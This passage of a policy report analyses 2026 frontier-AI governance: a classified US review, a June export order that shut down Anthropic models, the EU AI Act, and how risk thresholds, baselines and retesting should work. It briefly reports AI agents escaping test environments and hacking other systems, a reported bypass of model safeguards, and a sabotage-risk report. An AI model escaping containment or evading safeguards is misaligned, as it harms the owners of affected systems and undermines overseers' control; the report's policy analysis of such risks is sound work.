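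Participation is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if reviewers needed more time. It also notes that the order provides no new money for the work.

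### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, long before the benchmark was due, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. The company would need a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that another American company had reportedly warned senior officials of a way around the models' safeguards.

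Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign persons on such short notice, and disabled both models for everyone. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the export rules define a "foreign person" as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, with some exceptions for refugees and others. A Canadian studying in Boston would count as foreign on a student visa but not with a green card. Few software companies ask customers for proof of immigration status. The hospital's security team would have needed a licence for any member in the country on a work visa.

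As a test of danger, nationality is very weak. Suppose that foreign persons own 80% of dangerous accounts and 60% of harmless ones. Learning that an account's owner is foreign then multiplies the odds of danger by

$$\frac{0.80}{0.60} \approx 1.33$$

which raises the chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 7,500. These figures are only illustrative, but the share of dangerous accounts with foreign owners can't exceed 100%, so even in the extreme case the factor would be less than 1.7. An intelligence service could also recruit an American or use a stolen account. Once Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone, the measure did not separate dangerous users from harmless ones at all.

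The government was trying to stop a suspected leak, and a measure that stops everyone can be justified while officials find out how serious the problem is. But the Brennan Center notes that the order came before the classified tests could have been in use, so officials were acting on a tip. A few days of testing might have shown what Anthropic later reported, that weaker models could find the same flaws.

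The shutdown lasted nineteen days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how universities, health systems and banks that had built services on the models discovered without warning that the government could switch off an important supplier. They had no published criteria for judging when it might come back.

### Why treating remote access as an export was new

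Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. One was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis.

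Both grounds hold only if Anthropic was exporting something. If a company ships a chip or emails source code abroad, the recipient ends up with the item. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not a copy of the model. BIS, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Many companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June.

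Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. This is a fair inference, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The letter was new in two other ways. First, it seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, from January 2025, had covered model weights, which are files that someone could copy, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Second, no one had previously used the military-intelligence regulation, which is tied to particular countries, to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

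Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled, arguing among other things that it went beyond the department's legal authority. Because the government withdrew the directive, a court may have nothing to decide. If so, the department could use the same legal theory again against any company that offers AI over the internet.

The chip rule that BIS issued in November is on more familiar legal ground, because the licence it requires is for supplying physical chips.

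### From trusted partners to a limited preview

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Access now depended on being on a list rather than on nationality. The exemption applied to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, which had more safeguards, so for a few days a few organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. There is a reason to allow this, because knowing who the user is can be a better protection than a classifier. But it also meant that the student could not get homework help from Fable 5, which Anthropic had restricted so that the public could use it.

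The department lifted all the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The release therefore depended at least partly on promises about the company's conduct, and the government did not announce any test result the models had to achieve.

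OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released it that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

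The government limited GPT-5.6 and then approved it without the benchmark that was supposed to decide such cases, because the executive order did not require that benchmark until 1 August. Officials may have had other good evidence. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it and the government developed a repeatable process.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June events turned a voluntary scheme into a licensing system. The center is a left-leaning policy institute and a frequent critic of the administration, but its reasoning is persuasive. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it knew that one letter had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and it could not estimate the consequences of refusing. The arrangement still differed from true licensing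 because no statute made it an offence to release a model without approval. It also lacked the usual protections of licensing, such as published conditions and a right of appeal.

### A finished framework that outsiders could not read

A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only companies in the process would receive the details, and that it was unclear whether any allied government could be a trusted partner.

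Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on leaked details, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30 days, developers or officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release, which is sensible because an early version may lack some of the finished model's abilities.

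If the report is accurate, the definition has two serious gaps. The "state of the art" keeps advancing, so an equally dangerous model could fall outside the definition a year later. The framework also excludes open models and provides that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Restricting a model that people have already downloaded would achieve little, so a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still withdraw.

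A third limitation is that the order ties its review to a planned release, so the review does not cover a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the White House's framework to be published. Open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview, so the companies that knew the rules were mostly the biggest ones. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

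### Speed and secret tests, or notice and neutrality

The government's defenders can argue first that it needed to act quickly. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and an ordinary regulation takes months, but a working bypass can spread online within a day. A letter to one company takes effect immediately. The department could also lift the controls in a day once the problem proved manageable, whereas repealing a law might have taken a year.

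They also have a good reason to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, whichever suited them. Foreign intelligence services could learn from it which attacks the NSA considers practical, and a detailed report on one model might show criminals what to try before anyone fixed the flaws.

Those arguments justify secret tests much better than they justify a secret rule. De Mooy notes that export controls have for decades combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment. A company could look up the encryption key length or computer speed at which controls applied to its product. Such thresholds are harder to apply to AI, because a developer can read a key's length from the design but can discover a model's hacking ability only by testing it, and the result depends on the tools and computing budget used. Even so, the government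 could publish a screening test that any developer can run, with a stated budget, and keep its harder tests classified. A developer whose model completed the screening test successfully would know to expect a review.

Without a public threshold, a developer can't plan, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have moved the line for a good reason or to help a friend. The administration's treatment of Anthropic has raised this concern. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting Claude's use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center reports that people wondered whether this feud had influenced the export order, and that the administration's allies denied it.

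Neither the Brennan Center nor the Center for American Progress offers direct evidence of such a link, and the latter concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But secrecy also hurts officials who acted fairly, because they cannot prove that they did. Secrecy about how partners are chosen creates the same problem. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. Nobody has accused the government of doing this. But roughly 100 organisations have been approved and no criteria have been published, so a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the reason was security or politics.

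The NSA's position raises a less partisan problem. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) observes that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The agency also protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws helps with both, so the agency has an interest in how long it has the model before others do.

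### European powers and the research exemption

The June shutdown also cut off Anthropic's European customers, who had no say in it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the European Union to secure its own supply of AI. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

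The EU's AI Act relies mainly on a published training-compute threshold to determine which models face its heaviest duties. The Commission can also designate models under criteria set out in the Act, and must publish a list of those it treats as posing a systemic risk. Developers can release these models without permission, but they have continuing duties and must answer the Commission's questions. The Act is therefore better at holding developers to account than at stopping a dangerous release.

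The first major cases may concern the companies' own conduct. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models.

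Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. They argue that a research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act does exclude research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Two questions could decide the dispute. The first is whether the model was already on the market, because the exclusion covers only work done before then. If a company was testing a new version, the answer may depend on whether that version counts as a new model, the same difficulty that led Ball and Ramakrishnan to prefer rules about companies. The second is whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Act describes real-world testing as something a developer does deliberately, to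 gather data outside the laboratory. An accident does not fit that description well, though the owner of a hacked server would probably still consider the test a real-world one.

A broad exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and a developer that risked a fine whenever a test went badly might test or disclose less. Both companies had made their incidents public. But the people whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in the research. The Commission could respect both interests by not restricting what developers test, while enforcing duties to contain the tests and report escapes. The EU's courts would have to decide whether the Act allows this.

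### Public hazard levels and resident examiners

In November a proposal took nearly the opposite approach to the secret framework. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short outline that names no author, would have the US government define a public scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together within six months. It would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that set how laboratories handle different germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, a much wider range than the executive order's cyber benchmark.

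The outline would also place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards while a model was still in development, but would have no role in content moderation or business decisions. For AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, contractors would have to test their systems and disclose known risks, and could face civil liability for knowingly concealing a serious one.

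A public scale would give developers notice, and fixed levels would not shift over time as "state of the art" does. Resident examiners could also see how a company uses a model before release, which neither the 30-day review nor a test of the finished product would reveal.

Comparing AI models to germs has the same weakness as comparing them to scheduled chemicals, because a model may not stay at the same risk level as a known virus usually does. Officials can still publish a rough scale within six months if they admit how rough it is and revise it.

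Examiners who have access may also fail to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that its own supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The outline does not explain what an examiner could do if a company disagreed, how long a decision could take or how a company could appeal. Critics found the same omissions in the administration's scheme.

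### What a fair procedure would need

The three procedures that were operating in 2026 differ greatly in what they offer a developer that thinks the government has made a mistake.

| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Export order of 12 June | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Classified cyber benchmark | A reported way around its safeguards | Published compute figure, or designation under published criteria |
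| Who decides | Director of the NSA | Commerce Secretary | European Commission |
| Time limit | 30 days before release to partners, none after that | None announced | None for a full investigation |
| Reasons | The order requires none | Legal grounds, in a letter to the company | Preliminary findings and a hearing before any fine |
| Challenge | The order creates no enforceable rights | A lawsuit in federal court | Review by the EU's courts |

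Published criteria would help most, because every later step depends on them. De Mooy wants a developer to be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it. To make that possible under the existing scheme, the government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, but not the test questions. The Commerce Department could also use its export control list. Mayer Brown points to a holding category for newly controlled items, where the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

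The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital could then qualify because people's lives depend on its systems, even if federal officials had never heard of it. This would serve one aim of the executive order, which mentions rural hospitals among the operators that should get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

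Reasons should be specific enough for the developer to act on. De Mooy suggests a short list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. The government would explain its choice in writing and leave out only what it had to keep secret. If officials had been required to explain the June order in this way, they would have had to consider narrower measures. They might have told Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to an older model until the company had dealt with the bypass. This could have failed, because a trick that got past one classifier might also have got past a broader one. But it would have left the student, and most other users, with a working model while Anthropic developed the stricter classifier it introduced in July.

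Someone other than the original decision-maker should be able to review the decision. The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is limited. Their assessments would add time and cost, and the agencies would still make the final decision. A developer that disagreed would also need to be able to appeal to another authority. Secret evidence would not prevent this, since American judges already examine classified material in private. The Center for American Progress wants developers to be able to go to court whichever law the government relies on, and perhaps for Congress to be able to overrule a restriction.

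Customers also have a claim to be heard. The company that sued over the June order was a Fable 5 user, and a hospital that loses its security tools may suffer more from a shutdown than the developer. The public needs to know at least how many reviews there were, how long they took and how they ended. In June the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

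When time for review runs out, De Mooy would let the release go ahead unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its grounds. Overworked reviewers could then let a harmful model through by missing a deadline. The federal cybersecurity agency, one of those responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. That default is still reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can restrict the model later if a problem appears. It's much riskier for an open-weight model, because the release can't be undone, so a regulator could justify one short extension.

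Emergency restrictions should expire too, and so should any conditions attached to lifting them. Lutnick's power to reimpose the June controls has no announced end. A rule could limit an emergency order to 14 days unless a different official renewed it and gave written reasons. The order of 12 June would then have come up for renewal on 26 June, the day the government cleared Mythos 5 for its trusted partners, and the official renewing it would have had to explain why Fable 5 still needed to be off the market.

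## Revising the rule as models improve and spread

A permanent rule, like an emergency order, can outlast the reasons for it. As a capability becomes common, a fixed rule covers more and more ordinary use. Danger can also arise in ways the rule doesn't cover.

Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons had become too broad, and the company had admitted that many models already met it under a literal reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a narrower version, adopted in May. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have needed to recruit. The new wording is easier to defend, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company corrected a mistake or lowered its standards.

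Limits on training compute had the opposite problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that early rules relied on pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model then became more important, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the limit.

### How a moving baseline hides growing risk

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 15% to the risk from the models already available. Ten releases follow, and each adds 10%. All ten pass, but the increases compound:

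$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$$

| Release | Increase over the previous total | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 159% |

Total risk is now about 2.6 times what it was, although nobody broke the rule. If each release had used the full 15%, the risk would have quadrupled.

The drift comes from allowing an increase with each release as well as from moving the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, a standard that none of the ten releases would have met.

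Williams and colleagues found that at least six AI companies had safety policies that used competitors' models as a baseline, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, but they still let the least careful company set the level that the others have to beat, and that company could prompt several others to lower their safeguards at once.

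*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against also counting the models that companies expect their competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

### A fixed date, a cumulative limit or absolute harm

A regulator could compare every release with the same baseline date. In the example, the 15% limit would then stop the second release, because that release brings the total increase to 21%. Anthropic's new weapons threshold is similar, giving a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline.

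A world without newer AI gets harder to reconstruct every year. An uplift trial needs a comparison group without newer AI, but the internet now contains a lot of text written by newer models, and participants may have learned from those models for years. A fixed baseline date also does little to help decide which release to stop once total uplift has passed the limit, because every later model would fail, including one that added almost nothing.

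With a cumulative limit, the regulator would decide how far total risk may rise and let successive releases use up the allowance. If the limit were 50% above the starting level, the first four releases would fit, with a combined increase of 46%, but the fifth would bring the increase to 61% and exceed the limit. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar risk budget for the components of a single AI system. It stresses that risk changes with deployment, so a regulator would have to recalculate when a developer opened a vetted-access model to the public. A shared allowance would also encourage developers to release early, before others used it up. The regulator could reduce this rush by giving each developer a share, and by restoring part of it when a developer withdrew a model or improved its safeguards.

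The remaining option is to limit harm in absolute terms, regardless of how much harm competitors cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates why percentages mislead: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples of absolute limits from older industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

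*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm and deciding in advance how to respond to each tier. Such a scheme still needs a limit on total harm, because ten models that each added $49 million of harm a year would all pass a per-model limit of $50 million. It also needs numbers that companies have been reluctant to give. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could check.

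For common cybercrime, where insurers and victims record losses, a regulator could start with an absolute limit and correct it as data arrive. For biological weapons, a fixed date is more practical, because researchers can measure uplift but cannot yet confidently estimate deaths.

### When the same help is available elsewhere

Some people reject this whole effort because they think withholding what is already available protects no one. If an attacker can download an equally good model, a refusal mainly inconveniences legitimate users such as hospitals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and proprietary models helps defensive tools spread.

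Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument in its current policy. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore no longer promises to follow alone the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

The argument is correct when attackers can get the same help just as easily from another model. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that attackers know about the other model, can switch to it without much trouble, and gain nothing from using both. A criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may lack the hardware to run a large open one. Williams and colleagues think attackers probably would gain from using both, since two models often have different strengths. A company that wants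 to rely on the argument also has to show that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and less protected, usually without access to that competitor's tests.

Each company can accurately claim to add little risk even when the combined risk is very high. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. With only two developers it would be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* objects to institutions using marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks in this way. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could claim that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

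A developer therefore has good reason to stop blocking a specific piece of help that is available elsewhere, such as finding a flaw that every scanner detects, but that availability is a poor reason to relax all its safeguards in a field. Anthropic's policy sensibly requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

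### What restriction buys before open models catch up

A moving baseline is especially dangerous for open-weight models because it can't be moved back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall such a model after its release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open release only by how much risk it adds compared with the previous one.

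Open models still lag behind the best closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI put it at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025, though the two estimates used different methods. The lag limits how much harm restricting a closed model can prevent. In the earlier example, the model would add $160 million of harm a year. If an equally capable open model arrived six months later, restricting the closed one would prevent at most $80 million of harm before then.

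Whether restricting a model prevents harm after an open one catches up depends on what defenders do in the meantime. A few months may be enough to find and fix the worst flaws in widely used software, especially if defenders have the restricted model and attackers do not. Replacing an encryption standard or preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer, so a short delay would mostly postpone the danger. A government that restricts a model should therefore also plan how defenders will use the delay.

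Testing an open model before release doesn't settle how dangerous it will become. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that later training by users can weaken the model's protections and recommends fixed triggers for retesting. A bad result from these later tests could at least warn defenders.

### What export controls can still reach

The American rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains. Requiring a licence to export a file achieves little once anyone can download it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

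Chips are the clearest candidate. An attacker needs many chips to run a large open model against thousands of targets, and a developer needs even more to train the model's successor. Hosting is another, since many users rent access to open models from cloud companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule might stop a criminal with a rented account, but it would not affect an intelligence service with its own data centre. It would also make the models less available to American defenders.

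Governments can also try to lengthen the lag. Some developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of using it to steal intellectual property. Closed developers could look for signs of distillation in their account records. If they prevented some of it, open models might catch up more slowly, although nobody knows by how much.

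A government can most easily restrict publication by its own developers, but even that is legally uncertain in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. Foreign developers could keep publishing whatever the United States decides. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance them. A change in Chinese policy could affect the lag more than any American rule.

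The American debate has mostly been about whether to ban open models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed a letter against broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* more usefully argues that a ban is a terrible idea but that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. By that reasoning, the exemption in the White House's framework is a mistake, at least for American developers.

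### Retesting and safety margins

A regulator can require a new test after a set time, after a set gain in performance, or whichever comes first. Anthropic found that testing every three months, as its first policy required, forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and it once finished three days late. In October 2024 it switched to testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months of improvements made later in training.

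At METR's current doubling time, the time horizon grows about 3.2-fold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold on the older seven-month trend. The interval between tests would have to return to about three months to keep growth between them to 1.8-fold. A trigger based on performance would adjust automatically, as long as it measured improvement since the last fully tested model. If it measured improvement since the last release, a series of small gains might never trigger a test.

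A safety margin puts the line below the level that is actually dangerous, which gives a developer time to respond. If $T$ is the time between tests, $S$ is the time needed to prepare safeguards and $D$ is the doubling time, the danger level should be at least

$$m = 2^{(T+S)/D}$$

times the level at which the developer starts to act. With three months between tests, three months to prepare safeguards and a doubling time of 3.6 months, $m$ is about 3.2. If a model became dangerous at a 100-hour time horizon, the developer would have to act at about 31 hours. The cost is that some users would face restrictions up to six months before any model was dangerous.

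The formula assumes steady progress and a known danger level, and neither assumption is reliable. Anthropic originally wanted a sixfold buffer but later dropped the number. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that buffer and that its methods could not confidently predict one. A rough margin is still better than none, and a developer can make it less burdensome by using the time to prepare safeguards without activating all of them. OpenAI took this approach in June 2025, when it began strengthening its safeguards as its models approached its High threshold for biology.

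### Lifting limits and letting rules expire

Test results vary by chance, so a single threshold can cause restrictions to switch on and off. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that succeeds in at least 20% of 50 test runs. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score below the threshold about 44% of the time, so its developer could repeat the test until the restriction ended. If the regulator imposed the restriction at 20% but lifted it only below 10%, the same model would escape on about 2% of tests. But a developer who really had reduced the danger, bringing the model's score down to 12%, would remain restricted.

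A restriction may also become unnecessary without any change to the model, because defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. The condition for lifting a restriction should therefore include the harm the model could still do, as well as its evaluation score.

Expiry dates force someone to reconsider a number that nobody would otherwise revisit, like the $10,000 threshold above which American banks must report cash transactions. But a busy legislature might let a useful rule lapse, and companies might delay expensive safeguards hoping it would. The law could avoid this by letting only the number expire. If lawmakers failed to renew a compute limit, for example, developers might still have to report their largest models, and the regulator could set a temporary limit.

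Individual test results should expire too. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They mention stampr-AI, a project that checks whether the model behind a service has changed. Such a tool would be useful because a developer can change a model without renaming it, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

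### Definitions that move with the frontier

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The threshold rises as the best models improve, and the definition stops covering older models as they become ordinary. A small company that releases a model with two-year-old capabilities therefore does not need an expensive audit.

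Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems might qualify if progress slowed, and a great many might if it sped up. The first effect could be temporary, because other developers would eventually catch up with a leader that had stopped improving. The definition also depends on general ability, so it could miss a model trained on specialised biological data that was dangerous in one field and poor at everything else. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks and letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. The exemptions would reduce false positives but require staff who understand the technology.

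A definition relative to the frontier, such as the White House's, drops a dangerous model when better ones appear, even though more people probably have it by then. This is its greatest weakness for strategic harms. Such a definition is a good way to decide which new models to examine first, but it also needs a fixed test of dangerous capability, so that a model stays covered for as long as it can do serious harm.

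### When tests saturate

A test saturates when the best models succeed at nearly everything in it. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the test can't show whether the successor is slightly better or far more capable. A regulator applying a rule based on the increase since the last model would then approve every release. The regulator should treat a saturated test as evidence that models may have passed the threshold, and should not infer from a small change in the score that the risk has changed little.

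Anthropic faced this difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which was reasonable because the report would be useful whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

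A harder test takes time to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models soon solved that too. A regulator could commission the next test once the best model succeeds about half the time on the current one. In the meantime, it could ask the developer to make a positive case that the model is safe, using uplift trials, evidence about safeguards and records of real misuse. Making this case is more expensive than running a test and depends more on judgement, so someone independent of the developer should assess it.

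### Signs that a rule is failing

Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may try to get around thresholds and definitions to avoid regulation. One sign of this is a cluster of models just below a threshold. If a law required tests for models that used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and a year later twelve models had used slightly less and only one had used slightly more, developers would probably be staying under the limit on purpose, though perhaps only to avoid paperwork. The regulator could test a few of the twelve and lower the limit if they were as capable as models above it.

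Appeals can rise because a rule is catching more ordinary use or because the company has more customers. The share of blocks that reviewers reverse is more informative. If a company blocks 10,000 accounts a year and the number it restores rises from 200 to 900, either the classifier has become worse or ordinary work has changed. A low number of appeals is weak evidence of success, since some people who lose access move to another provider instead of appealing.

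Incidents among unflagged users are the most serious sign that the rule needs revising, but a regulator should expect some, because the classifier in the earlier example, combined with human review, missed 14 or 15 of every 100 dangerous accounts. If 40 of the next 100 attackers had never been flagged, the rule would be missing far more than its designers intended. The cases have to come from police investigations, victims or other providers, since the company's records of detected misuse leave these attackers out.

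A fall in the number of flagged accounts can also be misleading, because attackers may have moved to open models that no provider monitors. To check, investigators would need to record which model the attacker used in each serious case, and whether they accessed it through an account or ran a downloaded copy.
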